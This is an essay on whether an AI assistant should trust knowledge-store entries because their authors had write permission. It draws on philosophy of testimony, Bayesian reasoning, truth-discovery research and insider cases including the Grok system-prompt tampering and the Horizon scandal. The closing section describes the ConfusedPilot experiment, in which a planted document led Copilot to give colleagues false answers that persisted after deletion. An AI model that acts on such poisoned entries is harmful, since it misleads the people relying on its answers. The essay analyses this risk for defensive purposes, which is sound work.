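Writing an entry in the retailer's knowledge store can't make a disk fail or change how a cleaning product reacts with bleach. For claims like these, an author's permission to write can matter only as evidence. It is evidence if authorized people are more likely to write a claim when it is true than when it is false, and a bigger difference makes the evidence stronger.

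### Why authorized writers might be right

An operator may choose writers for their competence. If the retailer lets only its engineers write outage reports, the author of a report probably understands servers. But some operators are much less selective, and even a careful operator considers competence only in the subjects it has in mind. An engineer who got an account to write outage reports can often write about cleaning products too, and may keep the account for years after moving to another job.

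Writers may also take care because they would have to answer for mistakes. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume listed shame at being caught in a falsehood among the reasons for believing witnesses at all. This motive is stronger when each writer has their own account, because a manager can trace a false entry to its writer. But it works only for mistakes that are discovered. Customers will complain about a wrong price within a day, whereas a wrong explanation of an outage may never cause anyone trouble. The motive is also weaker when several people share an account, or when the writer is an AI agent with no job to lose. Employees also answer to their employer, so an engineer may find it safer to blame a disk than a director's decision to postpone maintenance.

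In some stores, a second person must approve an entry before it appears. Approval is useful if the reviewer would reject at least some false entries. A reviewer who reads only for spelling and tone, or who knows less about the subject than the writer, will not do that.

People with write access are often close to the facts, as when the engineer who replaced the disk writes the report. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the voice, but loses it if they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. On questions of chemistry, most of the retailer's staff are like the blindfolded speaker. Closeness can also bring a motive to mislead. An engineer whose faulty update caused the outage would know more about it than anyone else and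 have the most to gain from blaming the disk.

### Whether an assistant needs a reason to trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs reasons of this kind before believing a speaker. Hume thought that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts, and that our confidence should vary with that experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the modern form of this view, called reductionism. On this view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if they have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, reasons that don't ultimately rest on more testimony, and have no unanswered good reason to doubt it.

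The opposing view goes back to Thomas Reid, another eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. On this view, people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. If so, people would need no more outside support to believe testimony than to believe what they see.

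Both views have awkward results. If Hume's followers are right, it is hard to see how a three-year-old could be justified in believing a parent, or a traveler in believing a stranger's directions to a hotel. Reid's followers seem to permit believing an anonymous blogger if the reader has no particular reason for doubt. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no evidence against the report, but believing it seems rash.

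Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. One objection to the global version is that testimony is too mixed a category, since most people report their own taste in music accurately but are much less reliable about politics. The same objection applies to treating a knowledge store as a single source when it holds prices, outage reports and safety advice.

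A follower of Hume would say that the assistant needs a positive reason to believe an entry. Permission to write might be that reason, provided the assistant has evidence that this operator's writers tend to be right. The operator's assurance that the store is accurate is not enough, because it is more testimony. A follower of Reid would say that the assistant may believe an entry by default, whether or not its author had permission. Permission starts to matter when the assistant has some reason to doubt the entry, and the assistant then needs to know how strongly permission counts against that doubt. Neither view settles how much evidence permission provides. The two views differ most over entries about which the assistant knows nothing else, and the bleach entry is not one of these because the assistant already knows something about bleach.

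### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Default trust doesn't help when two entries contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. Goldman asks how a novice, who cannot judge the subject directly, could reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
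- the experts' interests and biases
- their past records

Write access most resembles a credential. Goldman gives weight to credentials because he assumes that the people who award them have checked that a candidate has mastered the field's methods and knows its basic facts. Administrators often grant write access without checking either.

An entry that includes its evidence, such as a log of disk errors from the minutes before the outage, gives a reader more information for judging the claim than a bare assertion does. Goldman thinks even a novice who cannot assess the evidence can learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. But a store seldom contains such a debate, and he warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are.

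To illustrate how interests can affect what experts report, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that the companies distorted anything, because they may have backed more promising drugs, but it is large enough that a reader would want to know who paid. Similarly, if an employee of the retailer wrote an entry about a rival's product, a reader would want to know that.

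Goldman suggests that experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when the astronomer makes it, but anyone in the right place can later see whether the eclipse happens. Similarly, a manager who knows nothing about servers can see whether they keep running after an engineer replaces the part the engineer blamed.

An assistant is not always a novice in Goldman's sense. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), which challenges his approach, agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, because training gives experts such an advantage. A model, however, has learned a good deal of chemistry, so it can check the entry about the cleaning product much as one expert checks another. But it is as much a novice as anyone about what happened in the retailer's server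 room last March.

### Putting a number on permission

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after reading the entry = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 2% chance means odds of 1/49. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would write the entry if the claim were true, divided by the probability that someone would write it if the claim were false.

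Suppose an authorized employee writes the answer to a yes-or-no question in the knowledge store. Careful and careless writers both try to get the answer right, while deceivers know the answer and write the opposite. The figures below are invented.

| | Share of writers, ordinary question | Share of writers, question someone wants to falsify | Accuracy on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 63.6% | 97% |
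| Careless | 9% | 6.4% | 70% |
| Deceivers | 1% | 30% | 0% |

On an ordinary question, the chance that an entry is correct is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0, or 93.6%. If the writers are equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, the likelihood ratio is 0.936 divided by 0.064, or about 14.6. An assistant that thought it 50% likely that a disk failure caused the outage should think it 94% likely after reading an authorized entry that says so. So believing an authorized entry is usually sensible on routine matters, at least if the real writers resemble these.

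The result is very different for a claim that was unlikely to begin with. Recalls are rare, so the assistant might give a particular rival's product only a 2% chance of being under recall. An entry reporting a recall raises the odds from 1:49 to about 0.3:1, a probability of 23%. The claim is more than eleven times as likely as before but still probably false. With the cleaning product, an assistant that had learned in training how dangerous such mixtures can be might start at 0.1%, and the entry would raise that to about 1.4%.

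Hume had made a similar point without the arithmetic. He defended an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, because the prince had never experienced anything like it and so needed very strong testimony. Hume also argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, a claim that starts at a 2% probability becomes more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 49.

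A source can also be highly accurate and still provide no evidence. If a clerk pastes the sentence "This product is not under recall" onto every product page, and 98% of the products are not under recall, the sentence is true on 98% of the pages. But the clerk would have pasted it onto a recalled product's page too, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the sentence shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether a product is under recall.

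### Questions that someone wants to falsify

The 1% figure for deceivers is an average over ordinary questions. Employees rarely have a reason to lie about opening hours, but some might gain if customers believed a rival's product was under recall. Those employees are also more likely than their colleagues to write about the rival.

Suppose the operator authorizes writers in the same way as before, but 30% of those who write on this question are deceivers, and careful writers still outnumber careless ones by ten to one. The accuracy of the writers' entries falls to about 66% and the likelihood ratio to about 2. An entry now raises the probability of a claim from 50% to only 66%, and that of the recall from 2% to about 4%.

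The problem would barely show up in a general audit. If ten entries in every thousand answer questions of this kind, the store's expected accuracy falls from 93.6% to 93.3%. That average applies to an entry picked at random, but a deceiver can word an entry so that a search finds it when customers ask about the recall. Authorized people have falsified real records, so the risk is real, but the retailer will rarely know what percentage to put in the table. The retailer can more easily ask who would benefit if people believed the entry.

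### Two entries that agree

Suppose a second entry in the store also reports the recall. If its writer copied the first entry, the second would be there whether or not the recall was real, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 23%. If instead a second writer from the ordinary mix looked into the matter without seeing the first entry, and the two writers' mistakes are unrelated, the two likelihood ratios multiply to about 214 and the probability rises to 81%.

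Goldman proves the general result with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence once we know what the guru thinks. The same is true of an imperfect imitator who would agree with the guru 40% of the time, whether or not the guru was right. Agreement is further evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

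The same condition determines how much evidence a reviewer's approval provides. A reviewer who approves every true entry and stops half of the false ones contributes a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability of the recall from 23% to 37%. A reviewer who approves everything contributes a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. Someone who reads a colleague's reasons and looks for problems the colleague missed before agreeing can therefore add support without redoing all the work.

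An assistant will often find it hard to tell from the text whether two entries are independent. Two employees may word a claim differently after hearing the same rumor, and one deceiver may use two accounts. The software can also make one source look like two, since a search may return two overlapping chunks that contain the same sentence. Whether language models discount such repetition is an empirical question.

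### When the assistant knows the writer's record

Permission is informative mainly because the assistant doesn't know which kind of writer made the entry. If it learns that the writer is careful, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.97/0.03, or about 32, and the probability of the recall rises from 2% to 40%. For a careless writer, the ratio is about 2.3 and the probability rises to about 5%. Neither calculation uses the fact that the writer had permission. A writer's record screens off permission if, among people with the same record on this kind of claim, those with write access are no more accurate than those without it. In that case, an emailed claim from a chemist with no account and a 97% accuracy record should get the same ratio of 32.

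Even a short record of a writer's accuracy can outweigh permission. Under the invented figures, an authorized writer who isn't a deceiver is ten times as likely to be careful as careless. If someone checks ten of the writer's entries and finds three wrong, that changes the odds. Careless writers produce that result about a hundred times as often as careful ones, so the writer is now about ten times as likely to be careless as careful.

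A writer's track record rarely makes permission completely uninformative. If someone has checked only one or two of the writer's entries, knowing how the operator chooses its writers still helps. Permission may also mean that the writer will face consequences if this entry is false, which may not have been true of the claims in their record. The record also has to concern the same kind of claim. A deceiver can enter 500 correct opening hours and then lie about a recall, and someone who had checked all of those entries would have no warning of the lie.

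### Estimating records from agreement

Few organizations record how often each writer is right, and checking entries by hand is expensive. Computer scientists have developed methods, known as truth discovery, that estimate how often each source is right from the way sources agree and disagree. A program first guesses how reliable each source is and uses those guesses to work out which claims are probably true. It then re-estimates each source's reliability from how probable its claims look, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

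*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, applied this idea to the web. It proposed judging sources by the correctness of their facts, as an alternative to outside signals such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. The team's software collected 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality. Because the software often misread pages, the team estimated its errors separately from the pages' errors. In their example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs read these six pages and two others, and their mistakes produce a tie, with twelve readings for each country. A method that treats every reading as a separate source can't attribute the tie to the programs' mistakes.

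Dong and colleagues scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for factual accuracy. They checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled facts were trivial, off topic or badly extracted, not because they were false. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy score. Write access, like PageRank, is evidence from outside the content itself. It may be better evidence than PageRank, since operators sometimes choose writers for their accuracy, but its value still depends on how closely it correlates with correct entries.

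Copying is a weakness of this approach. The basic model assumes that sources make mistakes independently and that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the possible wrong answers. Sources would then rarely agree on a wrong answer, so when they copy an error from one another, their agreement looks like strong evidence that it is true. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that some websites copy data from others, and said that detecting this across billions of sources needed more work.

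*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. The system keeps each source's documents separate. Before use, a language model answers a set of test questions from each source alone, and the system scores each source by how often its answers match the weighted majority. When a user asks a question, the system consults a few of the most reliable sources that have something relevant and takes a weighted vote. In one example, two sources with reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.29 dated a television season to November 2018, and one with a reliability of 0.86 dated it to November 2017. The weighted vote gives 2017, the correct year, although a simple majority would give 2018.

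The researchers also tried the method on two politicians and an account on X, using Google News to check what they had said. The estimated shares of true claims were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%. According to fact-checks, the real shares were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%, so the estimates were close for the first politician and about seven and eight points too low for the other two sources.

These were public claims that many news outlets had covered. The retailer's outage may have only one report, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialized topics are difficult for this reason, and that a reliable source can suddenly start spreading falsehoods, for example after someone hacks the account. An honest employee who turned dishonest would pose the same problem. The method also starts by weighting every source equally, so if most sources shared an error, it could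 presumably end up giving less weight to the ones that were right.

A simpler method weights sources by type, without estimating anyone's record. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability figure for its type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. Weighting entries by their writers' permission would work similarly. However, the improvement depended on labels that identified the weak sources, and an "authorized" label would help only if it separated accurate writers from inaccurate ones.

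Asking a model to judge trustworthiness for itself may achieve less. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small preliminary experiment in which a model assessed the retrieved documents before revising its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Open and restricted writing compared

Restricting who may write is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. The best-known evidence comes from comparing Wikipedia, where almost anyone can change most articles, with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which chooses its contributors and editors. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), published in the journal *Nature*, compared their coverage of science. According to Nature's *Britannica response*, its news staff asked independent scholars to review 50 pairs of articles without telling them which encyclopedia each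 came from.

In the 42 entries for which *Nature* reported results, Wikipedia averaged about four inaccuracies per entry and Britannica about three. Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005) reports that reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, along with 162 lesser problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Britannica's restrictions on who could write had therefore not kept out serious errors, and Wikipedia was nearly as accurate without them.

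According to *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*, a timeline of the dispute, Britannica responded in March 2006 by accusing *Nature* of misrepresentation, sloppiness and indifference to scholarly standards, and called for a retraction. *Nature* rejected the accusations and stood by the comparison. There is reason to be cautious about the size of the gap in any case, because the lesser problems included omissions, which are no reason to disbelieve what an article does contain, and a count of errors doesn't show how many correct statements surrounded them. But a science article contains many statements, so even if Wikipedia's true error count were twice as high, most of them would probably still be right.

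Also, few people have a motive to lie in science articles. *Nature* mentioned a Wikipedia article that falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy may have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. It also reported an accusation that the podcaster Adam Curry had removed references to competitors' work from the article on podcasting. Curry said he had thought he was making it more accurate. We can learn little about subjects like these from a comparison of science entries, or about the rival's recall from a store's average accuracy.

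Letting anyone write to a knowledge store lets in careless and dishonest people, but it also lets any reader who notices a mistake correct it. Restricting who can write can keep out corrections as well as errors. The retailer's chemist cannot correct the false entry about bleach, so it will stay until the chemist persuades someone with an account to change it.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming membership talks. The service answered 287 questions twice, once by searching the web and once from an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed many of the answers. They objected to at least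 one cited source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers.

Einarsson and colleagues point out that those two percentages are not comparable. Reviewers could object to an archive article only because it was out of date, and to a web page only because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Nobody tested whether the archive's articles were trustworthy, because they had already passed editorial review. The reviewers also judged the factual accuracy of both sets of answers. Of the answers that addressed the question, 89% from the archive and 85% from the web passed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The archive's answers had more relevant sources and more often needed only minor edits before publication, so the vetting may have helped.

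The archive's main weakness was its age. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated them since. Reviewers found that only 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web answers. The archive answers that failed usually did so because the archive lacked the material and the assistant said so. An article that editors were right to approve in 2012 could also have been wrong by the time the assistant cited it in 2026.

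## Authorized writers who put false content into trusted records

The shares of careless and dishonest writers in the retailer's example were invented, but real organizations have such writers too, and some have put false content into records that many people relied on. Security specialists treat much of this problem as insider threat. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes it as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm an organization's people, information or systems.

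The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US trade association, separately defines the unintentional kind as anyone with authorized access who, without malicious intent, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organization's information. Integrity here means protection from unauthorized or improper change. *Our Approach*, from the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, divides well-meaning insiders into negligent, mistaken and outsmarted ones, because calling them all negligent implies that they are to blame. The retailer's temporary worker, who misread the cleaning product's label, would probably be a mistaken insider.

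Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often insiders enter false data. The usual categories combine it with other misconduct. INSA's definition of insider fraud covers modifying, adding, deleting or misusing information for personal gain, and its examples include insider trading and embezzlement. CISA's list of harmful behavior runs from espionage to workplace violence. A total based on such categories could count altered and stolen records together. Organizations can also count only the incidents they discover, and a false entry that nobody questions looks like a true one. The best evidence therefore comes from individual cases, which show how false entries get in but are much less useful for estimating how often it happens.

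### An employee changes Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user, a baseball podcast, had asked for a Baltimore Orioles shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident."

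On xAI's account, the employee could edit the prompt but wasn't permitted to do so without a review. The new text went where Grok's legitimate instructions go, and presumably nothing in Grok's context showed that the text had skipped review. The case is more like entry (d) in the retailer's store, the instruction to tell customers about a rival's recall, than like a mistaken outage report. But people who read Grok's replies were getting claims about South Africa, and they could not see the instruction behind them.

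Users noticed within hours because the replies were plainly off topic. If the employee had told Grok to give the same response only when someone asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer, because each reply would have seemed relevant.

xAI reversed the change and promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, provided that the published text is the text Grok receives. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February. Two such explanations in about three months suggest that whatever xAI did after the first wasn't enough.

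Both explanations come from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming an embarrassing episode on an employee who broke the rules. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible. Outsiders could not easily tell which of Grok's answers the employee had affected.

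### Living people in the death records

The US Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pension system, keeps a database of people who have died, the Death Master File. It holds more than 142 million records going back to 1899, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration*. In April 2025 the agency added roughly 6,300 living immigrants to it. Multiple sources told CBS News that the agency had used false dates to classify them as dead.

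These immigrants had entered through "parole" programs under President Biden, which allowed them to live in the United States temporarily, and they had Social Security numbers so that they could work. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reported that, according to a White House official, the Department of Homeland Security had identified them as people on the FBI's terrorist watch list or with FBI criminal records. KSL NewsRadio reported that the administration had given no evidence for this. East Idaho News' *Social Security Administration listing thousands of living immigrants as dead* reported that the White House said listing the immigrants as dead would remove the "monetary incentive" to come and stay, and so encourage people to "self-deport". It also reported that the listing would make it much harder for those affected to use banks.

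Officials made the false entries to carry out a policy that the White House publicly defended, so this was not the work of a rogue employee. According to the headline of a Washington Post report cited in a letter from Senator Hirono's office, the administration "overrode Social Security staff" to make them. If so, the staff who normally maintained the records had less power to keep them accurate than the officials had to falsify them. An access control that checked only for official approval would have allowed the change.

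The administration began calling the database the "Ineligible Master File". That name fits the entries better, because a government can make someone ineligible for a benefit by deciding so, within the limits of the law, but it can't make someone dead by recording a date. The new name would help only if everyone who used the data knew about it. A bank whose software still treated every match as a death would wrongly conclude that living customers had died, as it did before.

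Only a month earlier, the agency had written that an "erroneously reported" death stops a person's benefits and can cause financial hardship, and that fixing the error is "long and challenging."

News organizations revealed the listing within days. In July, the New York Times reported that the agency was backing off and had instead marked about 6,300 noncitizens as "unverified" in the system that financial institutions typically use to check Social Security numbers, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That label doesn't assert that anyone has died, though it could still cause trouble at a bank. In an August letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the agency's Office of the Inspector General said it had asked whether the agency had recorded living noncitizens in the file (SSA OIG, 2025).

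The listing affected about one record in 22,500, so it barely changed the file's overall accuracy. An auditor who checked 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the false entries. But the file's overall accuracy did not show whether the entries for this group were true, because officials had chosen these people and entered false information about them on purpose.

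### An administrator who did not know Scots

Wikipedia has an edition in Scots, a language closely related to English. In August 2020, a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of it. The teenager had started at age 12 and made more than 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020. Newser's *US Kid Accused of Totally Mucking Up Scottish Wikipedia* (2020) describes the teenager as the Scots edition's main administrator, a role they had held for more than seven years.

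Verdict reports that the author appeared to be acting in good faith. The author translated individual words, sometimes incorrectly, and kept English grammar and sentence structure. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) put the author's share at a fifth or even a half of about 60,000 entries. DIGIT counted around 27,000 articles, which would be 45% of that total.

Almost anyone can write on Wikipedia, so the teenager didn't need to be an administrator to create articles. But being one made the teenager look trustworthy. Someone who wondered whether the Scots was authentic could have seen that the main author had run the site for years, and might reasonably have been reassured. Seven years without a scandal would have been a good track record if people who knew Scots had been checking the articles and finding them sound, but DIGIT reports that the author worked with no oversight.

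The articles were also more reliable about their subjects than about the Scots language. One began by calling the Roman Catholic Church the world's largest Christian denomination, with over a billion followers. An assistant that used this article to answer a question about Catholicism would have been right, but the article would have been a bad source for how to write that sentence in Scots. A reviewer who checked only the facts could have approved thousands of these articles without noticing that the Scots was wrong.

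The discovery embarrassed a small language community that has few reference works of its own online. National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* reports that some speakers hoped official recognition would help protect the language from anything similar.

### A group takes over Croatian Wikipedia

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a study based on interviews with Wikipedia editors and others, reports that a small group seized control of Croatian Wikipedia over about a decade and systematically added content reflecting narratives common on the Croatian far right. The group included several administrators who supported one another. It blocked or banned people who disagreed and reversed their edits.

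Editors complained on a site where volunteers from all of Wikipedia's languages can discuss problems, and by 2018 the regional press was covering the story. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, who found many examples of systemic problems. According to The Signpost (2021), a newsletter written by Wikipedia volunteers, the expert also said the "evident failure" of the complaints process pointed to a significant weakness in the self-government of the worldwide community and the Foundation's platform.

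Open editing did not protect Croatian Wikipedia from false content, because the administrators who decided which edits survived had taken a side. Agreement between articles therefore added little support. If administrators have removed every other version of a wartime event, six pages with the same account provide roughly as much evidence as one. A second administrator's approval would also add almost nothing if that administrator belonged to the same group.

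The Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions faced similar threats but seem to have largely avoided capture, so a shared language and culture don't explain it. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* suggests that the Croatian site was captured because it was a valuable target, newcomers had little chance to become administrators in its early years, and its editors preferred personal and informal arrangements to formal rules. This explanation comes from interviews about four communities, so it is plausible but unproven. If it is right, an operator assessing the risk to its own wiki should look at who can become an administrator as well as how many people can edit.

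The group of Serbian Wikipedia editors that the Foundation banned in April 2026 may not fit the same pattern. The Signpost (2026) found that, at first glance, the group included government supporters, government opponents and people with a fairly apolitical editing history, although outside media mostly described them as ultranationalists.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Software can be an authorized writer too. From 1999, British post offices used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to explain the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The firm counts 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. One subpostmaster,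 Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison.

Horizon's figures could be wrong because the software had bugs or because Fujitsu staff had changed the accounts. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that Fujitsu had an office that altered subpostmasters' balances as well as the program. A court that saw only the final balance could not tell whether it reflected the subpostmaster's transactions, a bug or somebody's correction.

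A change in the law made it harder to raise such doubts. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales could not use a computer record unless they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office disliked this rule, and the Law Gazette recounts that it "got its way" when the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 and Parliament followed the advice. Criminal courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Mayer Brown notes that a similar rule for civil courts ended in 1995, but no presumption replaced it.

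This presumption works much like the default trust that Thomas Reid's followers defend, which lets us believe a source until we have reason to doubt it. That can be sensible when the person with the most at stake can find reasons to doubt the source. The subpostmasters could see that the balance looked wrong but couldn't examine the software. In the Lords' debate of March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". Customers of an AI assistant are in a similar position, since they see the answer but not the knowledge store behind it.

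Objecting did not always help subpostmasters. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the House about June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office program called Capture. She defended herself in court, argued that the computer was wrong and gave her reasons. Beamish said the judge dismissed her argument out of hand.

The subpostmasters won in civil court in 2019, when a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing the shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions that had rested on Horizon data, but the presumption remained in force.

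### The slow reform of the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked lawyers and other experts whether the presumption should change. The consultation closed that April. Almost a year later the government had not announced a new law, so Baroness Chakrabarti proposed one as an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have removed the presumption. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged it or nobody could reasonably challenge it.

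Governments of both main parties had resisted this kind of change because almost every criminal case includes some computer evidence, and ministers feared long delays if prosecutors had to prove each time that a computer had worked. Kidron replied, in a speech collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), that the more common such evidence becomes, the less acceptable it is to place it "above the law". Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". Those countries' experience suggests that the ministers' fear is exaggerated, although it doesn't show how much extra work an English court would face.

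Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026, after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules. The rules under discussion are much more modest than the amendment. On May 1 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with conditions that were already law.

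Sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 set conditions on information that a person has supplied. Section 117 covers business records and requires, among other things, that whoever supplied the information could reasonably be supposed to have had personal knowledge of it. Section 129 applies when a machine's statement depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. Permission to use the system is not enough under either section. An assistant might well apply the same two tests to a stored entry.

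By the summer of 2026 even the modest version was not in force. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not discuss computer evidence at its next meeting, according to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made on June 29, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The draft rules would not have ended the presumption either. Arbuthnot, who was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, said the approach "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often isn't.

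### Workplace assistants and AI agents

*ConfusedPilot*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues, was an early demonstration that the same thing could happen with a workplace assistant. The researchers studied Microsoft's Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. An employee who could add a document to those files, but had no special control over the assistant, could make it give colleagues a false answer, even when the files also contained the correct one. In some tests, the false information still affected answers after the document was deleted.

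The paper described an experiment, not an attack on a real company, and Copilot and the models behind it have changed since, so it doesn't show how often a misleading document would work today. Microsoft's option to mark internal sites as authoritative should help when a false document is on an unmarked site, but it would make a false document on a marked site more prominent.

A larger change is that AI assistants can now write to these records themselves. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports that commentators, some of whom sell security products, now regard AI agents and automated workflows as insiders in their own right. That description is reasonable for an agent with write access. The agent has no grudge and nothing to gain, but it can misread a message as easily as a human insider can. Suppose the retailer's agent reads an engineer's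 email asking whether a disk failure caused the outage, and saves a note that a disk failure did cause it. The next agent to read the note will find a confident statement in the company's own records, with no sign that the engineer was only asking.

Few well-documented incidents from 2025 or 2026 involve a false entry by an employee or agent that misled an assistant's users. The clearest involved Grok, but the employee in that case changed the bot's instructions, not a stored fact. This might be because such incidents are rare, but there are also good reasons to expect that people would miss them or keep quiet about them.

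Someone who catches an assistant in a mistake will often assume that the model made it up, as models are known to do. They may correct the answer and never look at the store. If they do look, the false entry may not name its author, and an agent's note may have been overwritten by then. A company that finds the entry can fix it without telling anyone. Companies often have a legal duty to tell people when their personal data leaks, but they would rarely have to disclose that an internal wiki had the wrong cause for an outage. A false but plausible entry may also never produce a visible failure. The Grok incident became news because the chatbot brought up South Africa in a public conversation about baseball, on a site with millions of users. A wrong explanation given to one engineer in a private chat would attract no such attention.

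Some of the cases above took years to come to light even though the records were public or had been used to send people to prison. The problems with the Scots articles weren't exposed for about seven years, on a website that anyone could read. So a lack of reported incidents in private stores, which outsiders can't read, is only weak evidence that their contents are sound.

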